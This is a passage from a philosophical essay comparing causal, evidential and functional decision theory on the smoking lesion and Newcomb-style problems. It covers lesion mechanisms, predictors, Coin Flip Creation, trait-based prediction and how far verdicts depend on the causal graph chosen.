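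The $3,000 case still points to a fault in CDT as well as in the agent's design. The design explains why she doesn't know that she has the lesion, but not why she counts $1,000 of pleasure in the case where she lacks it, since she already knows that people without the lesion don't choose by the smoker's utilities. Giving her the FDT agent's more detailed graph wouldn't help, because she would still intervene on the act itself, which cuts the arrows that show which function is in control.

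## What follows if the lesion changes the decision algorithm

If the lesion works through desire, the three theories agree once people know what they desire. But a lesion might instead change how people decide. Suppose everyone likes cigarettes equally and has the same beliefs about them, but people with the lesion tend to reason their way to smoking while people without it tend to reason their way to refraining. The tickle defence then doesn't apply, because nobody has an unusual craving to notice.

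Nozick came close to this version in 1969. He admitted that his would-be academic could tell from his own preferences whether he had the gene, and then listed what a better example would need. The man's decisions, but not his preferences, would have to indicate whether he had the gene. Deciding against academic life would also have to remain a sign of good health, even for someone who did so only to get the sign. Nozick wasn't sure that the details could be made coherent. In the same paper he imagined two brothers in a prisoner's dilemma and a gene that inclines its carriers to defect. A brother who finds himself defecting can infer that he probably has the gene, so his brother probably has it too and will also defect.

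### Whether a lesion could work this way

Eells and Ahmed both considered whether the lesion might affect the decision rule, and both dismissed the possibility. Eells argued in 1982 that a rational person's beliefs and desires determine which act is correct for her, whether or not she has the lesion, so the lesion can change what she does only by changing what she believes or wants.

Ahmed argued in 2014 that a realistic lesion would make people smoke more even if they had never heard that smoking is a sign of anything. Such people would make the same choice under EDT as under CDT, so switching them from one theory to the other would not change whether they smoke. Ahmed concluded that the lesion must work some other way.

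The statistician Radford Neal (2026) answers both Eells and Ahmed in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. Eells needs everyone in the story to be perfectly rational. Trying hard to be rational isn't enough, because nobody can be mistaken about decision theory. But people have argued about Newcomb's problem for 57 years, so whichever side is right, many careful thinkers have been wrong for decades. Ahmed's argument works for the population he has in mind, but one can just as easily imagine one in which everybody has heard about the correlation.

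Neal tells a story about such a population. Long ago, everyone believed that smoking was correlated with cancer but did not cause it, although at that time there was no correlation. Everyone wanted to smoke but wanted much more to avoid cancer, and some people smoked while others abstained. Later, researchers found that smokers did get cancer more often, but when they randomly assigned people to smoke or abstain, the two groups got cancer equally often. They learned from interviews that smokers and non-smokers had the same beliefs and desires. The only explanation left is that something affects both the risk of cancer and the rule by which people decide.

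The initial false belief gets around Ahmed's argument. Without it, followers of EDT and CDT would all have smoked, so a lesion that influenced which theory people followed would have had no visible effect on smoking. Once everyone believed in the correlation, EDT's followers abstained and CDT's followers smoked. The lesion therefore affected who smoked, which made the belief true.

Neal grants that the story is implausible, but he doesn't think it much less plausible than a lesion that makes people love tobacco. He also finds it odd that Ahmed calls the mechanism absurd, since Ahmed argues elsewhere that a common cause affecting how people deliberate can undermine the tickle defence in a prisoner's dilemma. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Schwarz writes that it doesn't matter whether such problems could easily arise, provided we clearly understand what they would involve.

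### What the evidential agent does

Suppose half the population has the lesion. 90% of people with the lesion follow CDT and smoke, as do 10% of people without it. Everyone else follows EDT and refrains. Then 90% of smokers have the lesion, compared with 10% of abstainers. With the cancer rates used so far, an EDT agent who relies on these figures expects $109,000 from smoking and $892,000 from refraining.

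Neal thinks the agent should smoke even if the lesion changes her decision algorithm. Suppose you notice that people whose decisions seem sensible to you get cancer more often than people whose decisions seem foolish, perhaps because some gene affects both thinking and health. Neal doubts that it is even coherent to try to protect yourself by doing things you consider foolish. But he admits that one of the usual remarks about the smoking lesion is less convincing here. In the original problem, a smoker can tell an abstainer, "You could have done better." That is less clear if abstainers lack the ability to reason well about such choices.

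He leaves open whether some argument might allow the EDT agent to smoke. An obvious one extends the tickle defence from desires to decision rules. If she knows that she follows EDT, she belongs to a group in which 10% have the lesion, and that figure already reflects everything the lesion does to people's reasoning. She would then learn nothing more from her act about whether she has the lesion, so she could smoke. But if all the EDT agents accepted this argument, they would all smoke, as would the CDT agents, and the correlation would disappear. For the problem to last, people must be unsure which rule they follow until they see what they do. In the usual version, they must be similarly ignorant of their desires.

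### Paying to learn whether the lesion is there

Neal lets the agent pay a small sum, before she decides whether to smoke, for a test that shows whether she has the lesion. He assumes that knowing the result has no value in itself, positive or negative. The CDT agent declines the test because she will smoke whatever it shows. The EDT agent would also smoke whatever it showed, since once she knew the result, smoking would give her no further evidence about the lesion. Yet she would seemingly pay for the test, because without it she has to abstain. This strikes Neal as clearly irrational.

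Whether she would pay for the test depends on what buying it indicates about her health. In the invented population, refraining without a test is worth $892,000 to her. If only EDT agents buy the test, buying it is as good a sign of health as refraining, and the test followed by a cigarette is worth $893,000 minus the fee. She should then pay up to $1,000. But if people with and without the lesion buy the test equally often, a buyer has a 50% chance of having the lesion, and the test followed by a cigarette is worth only $501,000 minus the fee. In that case she neither buys the test nor smokes. So Neal's complaint is sound if buying the test is a sign of following EDT, which is a natural assumption in his story but not a necessary one.

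The philosopher John Pollock used a similar test to argue for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In his story the predictor relies on a gene, and you can be tested for it, free in one version and for $500 in another. Pollock says you would take both boxes after either result, so you should take both without the test and save the $500. Ahmed replied that the test changes the problem, because your choice is a sign of what is in the box only before the test. He sees nothing wrong with one act being rational before the test and another after it, and he thinks anyone who assumes otherwise has already assumed that EDT is false.

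If the predictor works from the agent's reasoning and not just from a gene, a functional decision theorist would reject an earlier step in Pollock's argument, the premise that everyone takes both boxes once they know what the boxes contain. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that someone who faces two transparent boxes should take only box B, even when she can see the million in it, because the predictor put it there expecting her to take only that box.

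### A lesion that overrides the decision

Whether FDT recommends smoking depends on how the lesion works. Everyone now values a cigarette at $1,000, so all FDT agents run the same function, F.

The crudest possibility is that the lesion takes over. A person who has it lights a cigarette whatever F returns, just as her knee jerks when a doctor taps it. The output of F then matters only if she doesn't have the lesion. With p as the probability that she has it:

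EU(F = smoke) = p × $11,000 + (1 − p) × $991,000

EU(F = refrain) = p × $11,000 + (1 − p) × $990,000

Smoking is better by (1 − p) × $1,000, or $500 if p is 0.5, because F controls only the people who lack the lesion. When the lesion affected desire, the gain was p × $1,000, because F(like) controlled only the people who had it. If the lesion takes over only with probability v, the gain is (1 − p × v) × $1,000. That falls to zero only if the agent is certain to lose control, in which case her decision makes no difference.

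If the lesion always takes over, an EDT agent's choice depends on what she counts as her act. If she counts the movement of her hand, refraining proves that she doesn't have the lesion, so she refrains. If she counts the conclusion of her deliberation, she learns nothing about the lesion from it, because the lesion takes over regardless of what she concludes. Her calculation is then the same as the FDT agent's, and she smokes.

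A commenter on Caspar Oesterheld's LessWrong post *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* gives an example of an override. Some people have a gene that makes them sneeze in bright light. Omega pays $1,000,000 to anyone with the gene and, separately, $1,000 to anyone who looks at a bright light without sneezing. Anyone who can hold the sneeze in should do so, including carriers who find it difficult. If the gene makes sneezing unavoidable, there is no point in asking whether carriers should sneeze.

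### A lesion that determines which algorithm people run

A subtler lesion could leave people in control of their acts but influence how they think. Perhaps it releases a hormone that makes people take to FDT, much as some people take to algebra. Suppose that 90% of the people who run F have the lesion. An agent who discovers that she runs F has had bad news, because her chance of escaping cancer is only 0.99 − 0.98 × 0.9, or 10.8%. But the news is equally bad whatever F returns:

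EU(F = smoke) = $108,000 + $1,000 = $109,000

EU(F = refrain) = $108,000

So she smokes. If F had returned "refrain", the hormone would still have made the same people run F, and they would have got cancer just as often. The lesion would just be correlated with abstaining instead. Replacing 90% with any other figure changes both sums by the same amount and leaves the gain from smoking at $1,000. If she isn't sure that she runs F, and the people who don't run it would act the same either way, the gain shrinks in proportion to her confidence but stays positive.

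The agent may well wish she ran a different algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a variant of FDT in which an agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function, rather than what would happen if her own function had a different output. They wanted to see whether this would avoid having to suppose something logically impossible. It doesn't, because in Newcomb's problem she would still have to imagine that the predictor of her actual function had foreseen what a different function would do.

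The variant wouldn't help with this lesion either. Given the causal arrows just described, exchanging her decision function for a healthier person's would not change her arteries. If she imitated people who run other functions and looked only at statistics about behaviour, she might feel safer, but she would still have the lesion.

This is FDT's reply to Neal's story, at least if the cause in it is unconnected to what the rules recommend. The FDT agent agrees with Neal that one should smoke, and she doesn't need a tickle or ignorance of her own algorithm to reach that conclusion.

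### A predictor who implants the lesion

Now suppose that, long before the agent chooses, a being predicts what F will return and implants the lesion in her artery if and only if it predicts "smoke". The being is right 99% of the time, whichever she chooses. As before, 99% of people with the lesion get cancer, compared with 1% of people without it.

If F returns "smoke", she can escape cancer in two ways. The being may have predicted correctly, in which case she has the lesion and needs to be lucky, or it may have made a mistake, in which case she doesn't have the lesion and only needs to avoid bad luck. The chance is

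0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198.

If F returns "refrain", the chance is

0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9802.

Adding the $1,000 for the cigarette gives:

EU(F = smoke) = $19,800 + $1,000 = $20,800

EU(F = refrain) = $980,200

The FDT agent refrains and is better off by $959,400. This is Newcomb's problem with some chance added after the prediction. The EDT agent also refrains. The CDT agent smokes because the being has already either implanted the lesion or left her artery alone.

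The FDT agent refrains if the being is right more than about 50.05% of the time. Since F controls her act, she can use the EDT agent's formula, $980,000 × (s − r) − $1,000, if she replaces s − r with D, the amount by which the probability of the lesion rises when she supposes that F returns "smoke" instead of "refrain". D is 0 when a hormone determines who runs F, however strong the correlation is, and 0.98 when the being is right 99% of the time.

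The implanted lesion and the natural one could be physically identical. A pathologist who examined the lesion could tell the agent how dangerous it was, but she couldn't tell the agent whether to smoke without knowing how it got there.

The being's method may also matter to a CDT agent. Neal argues that nobody could predict choices almost perfectly without simulating a person's thoughts in detail, and that such a simulation would be conscious. The simulated person couldn't tell that she wasn't the real one. So even CDT recommends taking one box in that version of Newcomb's problem, because the person deciding may be the simulation, whose choice determines whether the real box is full. A CDT agent who cares what happens to the real person could refrain from smoking for the same reason.

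### Predicting from what other people do

At the other extreme, a being could predict without looking at the agent. Neal describes an "impersonal" Newcomb problem in which everyone gets the same prediction. The predictor estimates what share of a population would take one box and fills everyone's box B if that share is more than half. Participants know the size of the majority, say 80%, but not which choice it makes. Anyone who considers herself typical should conclude from her own choice that most people probably choose the same way, so EDT tells her to take one box.

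Neal thinks she clearly should take both boxes. Within any one population, people who take both always leave with $1,000 more than people who take one, so two-boxers can't be criticized for ending up poorer. He uses this case to argue that someone who smokes when the lesion affects decision rules, and who takes both boxes here, should also take both in an ordinary Newcomb problem if the predictor relies on statistics about groups.

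FDT's answer to the impersonal problem depends on how many people run F. Suppose that 60% of the population do and that the other 40% split evenly between taking one box and taking both. If F returns "one box", 80% take one box and everyone gets the million. If F returns "both", 20% take one box and nobody gets the million. Both results fit what the participants know, and the FDT agent takes one box. If instead only one person in a thousand runs F, its output can't turn an 80% majority into a minority, so the FDT agent takes both boxes and gets the extra $1,000.

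Neal's example of the two-boxer who can't be taunted gives weaker support for two-boxing in the first of these populations. She leaves with $1,000 more than her neighbours, but if she runs F, box B is empty for everyone in her town. Neal would answer that her decision didn't empty it, and that the other people who run F would have acted the same way whatever she chose. This is the same dispute as in the prisoner's dilemma between twins, except that a whole town replaces the second twin.

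### A gene for taking two boxes

Oesterheld asked why people who take one box in Newcomb's problem don't also refrain from smoking or chewing gum. In his version of Newcomb's problem, a study has found that most people who take both boxes have a certain gene, which one-boxers lack. Omega looks at your DNA instead of simulating you, and puts the million in box B unless you have the gene. Since Omega only converts genes into money, leaving it out of the causal diagram gives the diagram for the chewing-gum problem. Oesterheld presumed that most LessWrong readers would take one box here. If so, they need a reason to chew the gum when the two problems have the same causal structure.

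One reply in the discussion is that the answer depends on how Omega chose the gene. Suppose, for example, that 40% of people have a gene G that makes them run F, 30% have a gene H that makes them take both boxes on impulse, and the other 30% take one box. Omega surveys what people do in this problem, finds the gene that is most common among two-boxers, and leaves box B empty for everyone who carries it.

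If F returns "both", most two-boxers carry G, so Omega looks for G and every FDT agent gets $1,000. If F returns "one box", the only two-boxers are the people with H, so Omega looks for H and every FDT agent gets $1,000,000. F should therefore return "one box". If Omega instead chose between G and H by tossing a coin, FDT agents would have a 50% chance of a full box whatever F returned, and they would expect $501,000 from taking both boxes and $500,000 from taking one.

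The medical cases have no equivalent of Omega's survey, since nobody searches the genome for whichever gene goes with chewing gum and then gives its carriers abscesses. Oesterheld objected that the body responds to the abscess gene as reliably as Omega responds to the two-boxing gene. He is right, but the FDT agent can accept this. If her decision function had returned something else, her body would still have responded to the same gene, while Omega, after its survey, would have read a different one.

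Another participant suggested that the survey serves the same purpose as a simulation, provided the people in it think as you do. If they chose on impulse or had never heard of the results, their choices are weak evidence about yours, which is the reference-class problem again.

Another commenter compared the gene to a variable, TMP3, in an AI's source code. Programs with TMP3 set to "true" tend to take one box, and Omega checks the variable to decide whether to fill box B. He argued that an AI that read its own code and found the value could still take both boxes, and should, because this would not change Omega's decision. His opponent answered that if the correlation is perfect, an AI with the value "true" will end up taking one box even after reading its code, perhaps because it changes its mind. The commenter who made the comparison replied that if something could force his decision in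 this way, he would have no decision to make.

They were imagining different mechanisms. A variable that merely correlates with one-boxing is like the hormone, and a variable that forces one-boxing is an override. Neither gives an FDT agent a reason to take one box. She would have a reason if Omega had chosen the variable by analysing what programs with each value would decide.

### An agent whose maker flipped a coin

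A thought experiment called Coin Flip Creation is harder to classify. Omega tells you that it flipped a coin on the day it made you. If the coin landed heads, Omega made you so that you would take one box in this very problem, and it put $1,000,000 in box B. If the coin landed tails, it made you so that you would take both boxes, and it left box B empty. Omega doesn't reveal how it ensured your choice. It may have given you a particular decision theory, or added one fixed rule to an ordinary human mind.

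EDT recommends taking one box, because everyone who does so gets $1,000,000 and everyone who takes both gets $1,000. Choices and outcomes match perfectly, as they do with the buttons in *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*.

Many people object that you have no choice to make, because Omega already made it for you. The usual answer is that physics has determined everybody's choices in much the same way, and people still have to deliberate. A chess computer's moves are determined too, but it would play badly if it stopped looking ahead because of that. The objection is stronger if Omega used a fixed rule that overrides your reasoning. Then the output of F makes no difference to what you do, and you can expect $500,500 whatever F outputs, halfway between a one-boxer's $1,000,000 and a two-boxer's $1,000.

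If F does control what you do, the case for taking both boxes is straightforward. How the coin landed doesn't depend on your reasoning, so you should hold it fixed, as you would a lesion. With even odds of heads and tails, you get $501,000 on average if F returns "both" and $500,000 if it returns "one box".

Those sums include a case that Omega has ruled out, in which the coin lands heads and you take both boxes. The argument on the other side is that Omega had to know what its design would do to make sure that you would take one box, so its choice of design depended on what F returns. Omega would use F only after heads if F returned "one box", and only after tails if it returned "both". Whether agents who run F face full boxes or empty ones therefore depends on F's output.

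The coin stays as it is in this second argument too. What changes is who ends up standing in front of the boxes, and so the answer depends on whose money the agent counts:

| What the agent supposes | F returns "one box" | F returns "both" |
|---|---|---|
| F stays in control, whatever the coin | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Omega uses F only where it fits, and she counts the money of whoever is there | $500,500 | $500,500 |
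| Omega uses F only where it fits, and she counts only the money of agents who run F | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The last row is the best case for one-boxing, and it fits the standard that Yudkowsky and Soares use elsewhere, which is how much a theory's followers gain on average. But in 200 creations, half of them after heads, there are 100 full boxes, 100 people who take only box B and 100 who take both, whatever F returns. If F returns "one box", the agents who run it get the millions, and if it returns "both", agents of some other kind get them. One-boxing increases the number of full boxes in Newcomb's problem, but here it only affects which agents get them. An agent who wants the money for a hospital, and trusts the others to give it to the same hospital, therefore has no reason to prefer either output.

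A small change to the story removes the disagreement. Suppose that after making the agent, Omega simulates her decision and fills box B only if the simulation takes one box. An FDT agent now takes one box even if she holds both the coin and her own design fixed, because the simulation computes F. Defenders of EDT find it odd that this matters, since the same people get the same amounts as before. It matters to an FDT agent because the money now depends on her output by a route that doesn't go through her creation. Without the simulation, she has to decide whether to let her own existence vary when she imagines a different output, and she can apply Yudkowsky and Soares's formula to answer this only after someone has drawn the graph.

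The same doubt would arise about smoking if a being flipped a coin and created either a smoker with the lesion or an abstainer without it. It doesn't arise if the lesion grows by itself and happens to make people run F. Such a lesion would make them run F whether F returned "smoke" or "refrain", so an FDT agent can't avoid having the lesion by returning a different answer.

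## Whether the verdict depends on how the problem is modelled

Coin Flip Creation is hard for FDT because people disagree about which graph to draw. Nearly everyone would draw the same graph for the smoking lesion, but someone still has to draw it before using FDT to choose an action. Critics say that the choice of graph determines FDT's answer.

### The graph as an input

Yudkowsky and Soares write the theory as a function, FDT(P, G, x). P is the agent's probability distribution and x is what she has observed. G is a graph showing how a change in one variable would change the others, where a variable can be the output of a mathematical function.

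An evidential agent's probabilities are the same in Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion once the variables are relabelled, so the probability distribution P alone can't distinguish the two. FDT distinguishes them by the graph G, which has an arrow from the agent's output to the prediction in Newcomb's problem but no arrow from her output to cancer in the smoking lesion. Adding a strong enough arrow to cancer makes the FDT agent refrain from smoking, even though the statistics and her desires stay the same.

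Functional decision theory's formula can recommend smoking only if someone has already judged that cancer doesn't depend on what the agent's decision function returns. Given that judgement, her risk of cancer is the same either way, so the formula recommends the cigarette, which is worth $1,000 to her. Yudkowsky and Soares judge that cancer doesn't depend on the function's output because a lesion, unlike a predictor, neither models the agent nor evaluates her decisions. But they give no general method for working out what depends on a function's output.

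Yudkowsky and Soares say they would have preferred an operator that supposes any logical sentence to be true and updates everything else to match. It could be used, for example, to work out how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false (both are unproved claims in mathematics). They don't know how to define such an operator, so they ask for the graph instead. They call deducing subjunctive dependence from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem" for FDT, and they aren't sure that Pearl's framework is suited to it. The philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) is harsher, describing FDT as "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note".

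In comments on MacAskill's draft, Demski suggests that the dependence might be subjective, as many people think probabilities are. Two FDT agents with the same evidence could then draw different graphs, and FDT would provide no basis for saying that the one who refrained from smoking had made a mistake. Demski grants that more indeterminacy is worse than less.

The objection is too strong if it means that the formula never affects the verdict. When smoking causes a $3,000 illness in people with the lesion, the FDT agent refrains because of how the formula weighs the case in which F(like) is not in control. But the graph alone determines whether cancer counts against smoking.

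### What to hold fixed in an impossible supposition

Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal. One of his objections, published in *On Functional Decision Theory*, is that we have no good model of how to suppose something impossible. Mathematicians do suppose impossible things in proofs by contradiction, such as when they suppose that there is a largest prime and derive a larger one. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so they could derive any other statement from the same supposition.

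Consider an agent who has the lesion, so that F(like) returns "smoke", and who supposes that it returns "refrain". If she reasoned from this false supposition as mathematicians do in proofs by contradiction, she could conclude both that she would be free of the lesion and that she would have it. In Schwarz's example, one could similarly conclude that the box in Newcomb's problem would contain a round square. MacAskill reaches a similar result by imagining the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Because physics relies on arithmetic, he pictures a world without atoms, where nothing of value exists.

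The do operator avoids this trouble because it involves no logical derivation. The agent sets the output to "refrain" and changes only what the arrows lead to, so she never derives the contradiction. But logic gives no more reason to hold the lesion fixed than to hold a predictor's forecast fixed. The lesion stays fixed because the modeller drew no arrow to it, so the result again depends on the graph.

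Schwarz also asks whether an agent who supposes a different output in one problem may hold fixed the output in another. If she may not, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in another problem. In the smoking lesion, the question is whether F(dislike) changes along with F(like). The answer does not affect what FDT recommends in the original problem, but it can reverse the recommendation when smoking causes the $3,000 illness.

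Schwarz's third worry is that FDT can make an agent's probabilities incoherent. An agent who is certain of elementary arithmetic and of how her function works is certain of facts that entail the function's actual output. If she supposes a different output and stays certain of those facts, her degrees of belief no longer obey the laws of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem by James Joyce, which derives expected-utility maximisation from more basic principles of preference and belief, also covers FDT. Schwarz points out that the theorem requires coherent probabilities under every supposition.

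Yudkowsky and Soares describe the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. An FDT agent has an easier task than reasoning about impossibilities in general, because she only needs to know what would change if her own algorithm had a different output. The comparison with mathematicians is fair while she is still working out what her function returns, but less helpful afterwards. A mathematician who has proved the conjecture can stop asking what would happen if it were false, whereas the FDT agent in Newcomb's problem must still say what would happen if she took both boxes, even though she is nearly certain that she takes one.

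Demski points to simplified formal models in which the question has a precise answer. In one, an agent's alternatives come from what it can and can't prove about itself. These models show that the idea isn't hopeless, but someone has to write the agent's surroundings into them as formal statements. For an arterial lesion, that means deciding beforehand whether the lesion depends on the agent's program.

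One could also drop the impossible supposition. Schwarz wonders why the agent doesn't simply suppose that she is the kind of person who would choose a given act in this problem, since there could well be such people. A commenter on MacAskill's essay offers a similar version of FDT, in which you use CDT to decide how to build an agent who will later face the problem, and the right act is whatever that agent would do. You should build a one-boxer for Newcomb's problem, because this causes the predictor to fill the box, and a smoker for the smoking lesion problem, because this has no effect on lesions.

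This gives both of FDT's answers using only causal arrows, but it loses some of the cases Yudkowsky and Soares care about. If someone else built the agent's twin, your choice of design doesn't affect what the twin does, so you should build a defector. Most critics will also say that this approach answers a different question. MacAskill agrees that one should become the sort of person who cooperates, but still holds that defecting is the right act. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) reports that many people have noticed this difference in aims, and describes the debate as stuck, with each side unwilling to give up its intuitions.

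### Predictors that go by a trait

MacAskill imagines a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor doesn't model anyone's reasoning and knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Nationality then plays the same role as the lesion, since it correlates with the choice, determines what the boxes contain and was fixed before the agent began to think. On the natural reading, FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people are like this, so FDT would recommend taking both boxes in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it.

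Neal examines this kind of predictor because somebody could set one up today. The predictor sorts people into categories, such as those with a college education and high blood pressure, and looks up how often people in each category have taken one box. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and 70% of one group and 30% of the other take one box. If the predictor expects everyone in the first group to take one box and everyone in the second to take both, it will be right about 70% of one-boxers and 70% of two-boxers. An EDT agent who doesn't know whether most of her group takes one box expects $700,000 from one box and $301,000 from both, so she takes one. Neal thinks she should take both, for the same reason that she should smoke.

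The disagreement disappears if the agent knows how her group tends to choose. Neal discusses a game-show story in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. If the contestant knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, she can work out that her box is empty before she decides. She then learns nothing more from her choice, just as someone who has noticed her urge to smoke learns nothing more from smoking.

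For an FDT agent, it matters whose choices produced the statistics. Demski imagines that 10% of Scots grew up with a certain fairy tale, and that having read it too is part of why you take both boxes. If you suppose that you take one box instead, perhaps you should suppose that the other readers do too.

As in Neal's impersonal problem, this matters only if there are enough readers to change what the predictor expects of Scots. FDT's advice can therefore vary even when the predictor uses the same method.

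Other defenders accept that FDT recommends taking both boxes when the predictor goes by nationality, and think this is right, because leaving $1,000 behind can't change anyone's nationality. This seems the better reply, but it means giving up the idea that one-boxing is correct whenever the predictor is reliable. FDT therefore won't suit people who favour one-boxing simply because one-boxers get rich.

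### Where a lesion becomes a predictor

MacAskill's boundary argument starts with a physical process, S, which resembles the lesion. It makes people inclined to take one box and also affects whether there is money in the box. If S does this by itself, FDT recommends taking both. If instead a person examines S, sees that it will make you a one-boxer, and fills your box, MacAskill presumes that FDT recommends taking one. He finds it arbitrary that a person in the causal chain should matter so much, when that person might only half understand what she is doing. One could also make S gradually more complex until it amounted to a predictor, and at some point a tiny physical change would reverse FDT's advice.

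The example with the person is the weaker of the two. A commenter who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that S is still upstream of the decision, so the FDT agent still takes both boxes. MacAskill's description fits two readings. The reply is correct if the person only checks for S, as Omega might check for a gene. But if she works out what someone with S would conclude after thinking the problem through, she has modelled the agent's reasoning and FDT's advice changes.

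The same commenter objects to the gradual series on the grounds that people's best choices often change abruptly. A traveller comparing two hotels will switch when the price of one rises slightly above that of the other. Demski adds that CDT's recommendations can also change abruptly, since a small physical change can alter what causes what. For example, a one-millimetre cut in a wire is enough to stop a switch from controlling a lamp.

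These replies show that a sudden change in advice is not in itself an objection. Let D again be the amount by which the probability of the lesion rises when the agent supposes that F returns "smoke". If everyone values a cigarette at $1,000, the agent refrains once D exceeds about a tenth of a percentage point. If D rises smoothly from 0 for a natural lesion to 0.98 for a good predictor, the change in advice is no more objectionable than the traveller's. But the traveller can look up hotel prices, whereas nobody knows how to measure D for a person who half understands what she is doing. And D will jump if it depends on whether something counts as running the agent's algorithm, with no degrees in between.

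MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about which algorithm a physical object runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. The calculator gives the negative of each of our answers if the sign means the same there as here, but gives our answers in a different notation if the sign means the opposite. One defender replies that the choice of description makes no difference, because we can translate one display into the other.

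Translating physical states into outputs works for identifying calculators that implement the same function, but it is not a sufficient test. Take a population of FDT agents in which exactly the people with the lesion like smoking. If we read "lesion" as "smoke" and "no lesion" as "refrain", the state of each agent's artery matches her decision. Levinstein and Soares hold that different implementations of one function have the same results even under counterfactual suppositions. If arteries counted as implementations, the model would therefore connect the agent's decision function to cancer, and she would refrain. A defender can exclude arteries by requiring implementations to match on other inputs too. Two calculators still agree when we enter a new sum into both, but a rise in the price of cigarettes could change an agent's decision without changing her artery.

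The boundary matters in practice because the stakes are unequal. Suppose the agent thinks that her lesion, if she has one, is probably natural, but assigns probability m to the graph in which the being from the previous section predicts her choice with 99% accuracy and implants the lesion if it expects her to smoke. Averaging over the two graphs, she loses $960,400 × m by smoking and gains $1,000. She refrains if m is more than about 1 in 960, so FDT recommends smoking only to someone who is almost certain that any lesion she has is natural.

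### Conditioning on the output

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares mention what they describe as an evidential version of FDT, which would not need the graph. The agent would condition on the output of her decision function instead of intervening on it, so P(o | F = a) would replace P(o, if a).

Return to the model in which only people with the lesion like smoking. Let s* be the probability of the lesion given that F(like) returns "smoke", and r* the probability given that it returns "refrain". If F(dislike) certainly returns "refrain", smoking beats refraining by

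$1,000 × s* − $980,000 × (s* − r*).

If the output is independent of the lesion, s* and r* both equal p. The gain is then p × $1,000, the same as with the graph, and the agent smokes. But the independence has to be almost perfect, because if s* is 0.5, she refrains once s* exceeds r* by about 0.05 percentage points.

In ordinary cases, there is good reason to expect the output of F(like) to be independent of how many people have the lesion. The first is a mathematical fact and the second a biological one, and learning one usually gives no evidence about the other. An EDT agent who doesn't know her desires can't assume that her act is independent in this way, because the act also reveals which function is in control. Conditioning on the output of F(like) does not reveal this, so this version of FDT improves on EDT without any graph.

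The independence fails, however, if the agent knows statistics that her own function helped to produce. Imagine a town in which everyone follows FDT and 70% of people smoke, but nobody knows how common the lesion is. If F(like) returns "smoke", F(dislike) must return "refrain", or everyone would smoke. The smokers are then the people with the lesion, so 70% have it. If F(like) returns "refrain", the smokers can only be people without the lesion, so 30% have it. (It would be odd for only the people who dislike cigarettes to smoke them, but the agent hasn't yet worked out what either function returns.) Her expected utilities are:

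E(V | F(like) = smoke) = 0.7 × $11,000 + 0.3 × $990,000 = $304,700

E(V | F(like) = refrain) = 0.3 × $10,000 + 0.7 × $991,000 = $696,700

Here V is the value of the outcome. The agent who conditions refrains because refraining would be better news about the lesion than smoking, which is the mistake people accuse EDT of making. An agent who intervenes instead holds the number of lesions fixed and lets the number of smokers change, so she smokes. The agent who conditions could get the same answer by first setting aside the town's smoking figures. But to choose which facts to set aside, she would need the information in the graph about which facts depend on her function's output.

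Conditioning also fails once she has worked out what her function returns, because she would then have to condition on a sentence she knows is logically false. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody has formally defined such probabilities. Logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical claims not yet proved or refuted, helps before she knows the output. But according to Demski, it has so far produced only something closer in spirit to EDT, which agrees with FDT in some problems but not in general.

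### What an experiment could settle

CDT needs a causal graph too, as Yudkowsky pointed out in 2010 and Demski repeats in reply to MacAskill. A causal theorist who recommends smoking has also left out an arrow, the one from smoking to cancer, and her advice is just as sensitive to a mistake in the graph. If smoking raised the risk of cancer by more than a tenth of a percentage point, the CDT agent would refrain.

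Researchers can, however, check the causal theorist's graph, for example with the randomised trial in Neal's story. If half the population has the lesion, about 50% of each group in the trial will get cancer. When people choose for themselves in the model with two functions, 99% of smokers and 1% of abstainers get it, so the trial shows that smoking isn't responsible for the difference. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that Pearl has a compelling account of how to infer causes from experiments, and that nobody has one for the other kinds of subjunctive dependence.

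A trial of this kind doesn't test the arrow from the decision function's output to cancer, because a coin toss determines who smokes, not anyone's decision function. The surgeon described earlier predicts which people with the lesion will refrain and repairs their arteries. If the researchers toss their coin after she has finished, cancer will be equally common in both groups, just as it would be if there were a lesion but no surgeon. Yet an FDT agent in the surgeon's care should refrain.

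A better experiment would change people's reasons and leave the choice to them. Long before the surgeon examines anyone, the researchers could promise a randomly chosen half of the population $2,000 each for not smoking. Everyone in that half then decides to refrain. The cancer rates would be:

| | Natural lesion | Surgeon who predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A coin makes them smoke | 50% | 50% |
| A coin makes them refrain | 50% | 50% |
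| They choose, without payment | 50% | 50% |
| They choose, with $2,000 for refraining | 50% | 1% |

The payment reveals the surgeon's prediction and shows that arteries don't compute anyone's decision. The lesion matched people's choices before the researchers offered money, but not afterwards.

A causal theorist can accept every figure in the table. She will say that the payment caused the surgeon to repair more arteries, but that this is no evidence about what a decision does once the surgeon has left. The experiment compares what a function returns for two different inputs. No experiment could show what would happen if the function returned something else for the same input, just as no engineer could make 6288 + 1048 equal 3159 and observe the effect on calculators. Researchers can gather evidence that the surgeon's forecast and the patient's choice come from the same function. But FDT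 and CDT disagree about whether a patient who imagines choosing differently should also imagine a different forecast, and no data bear on that question.

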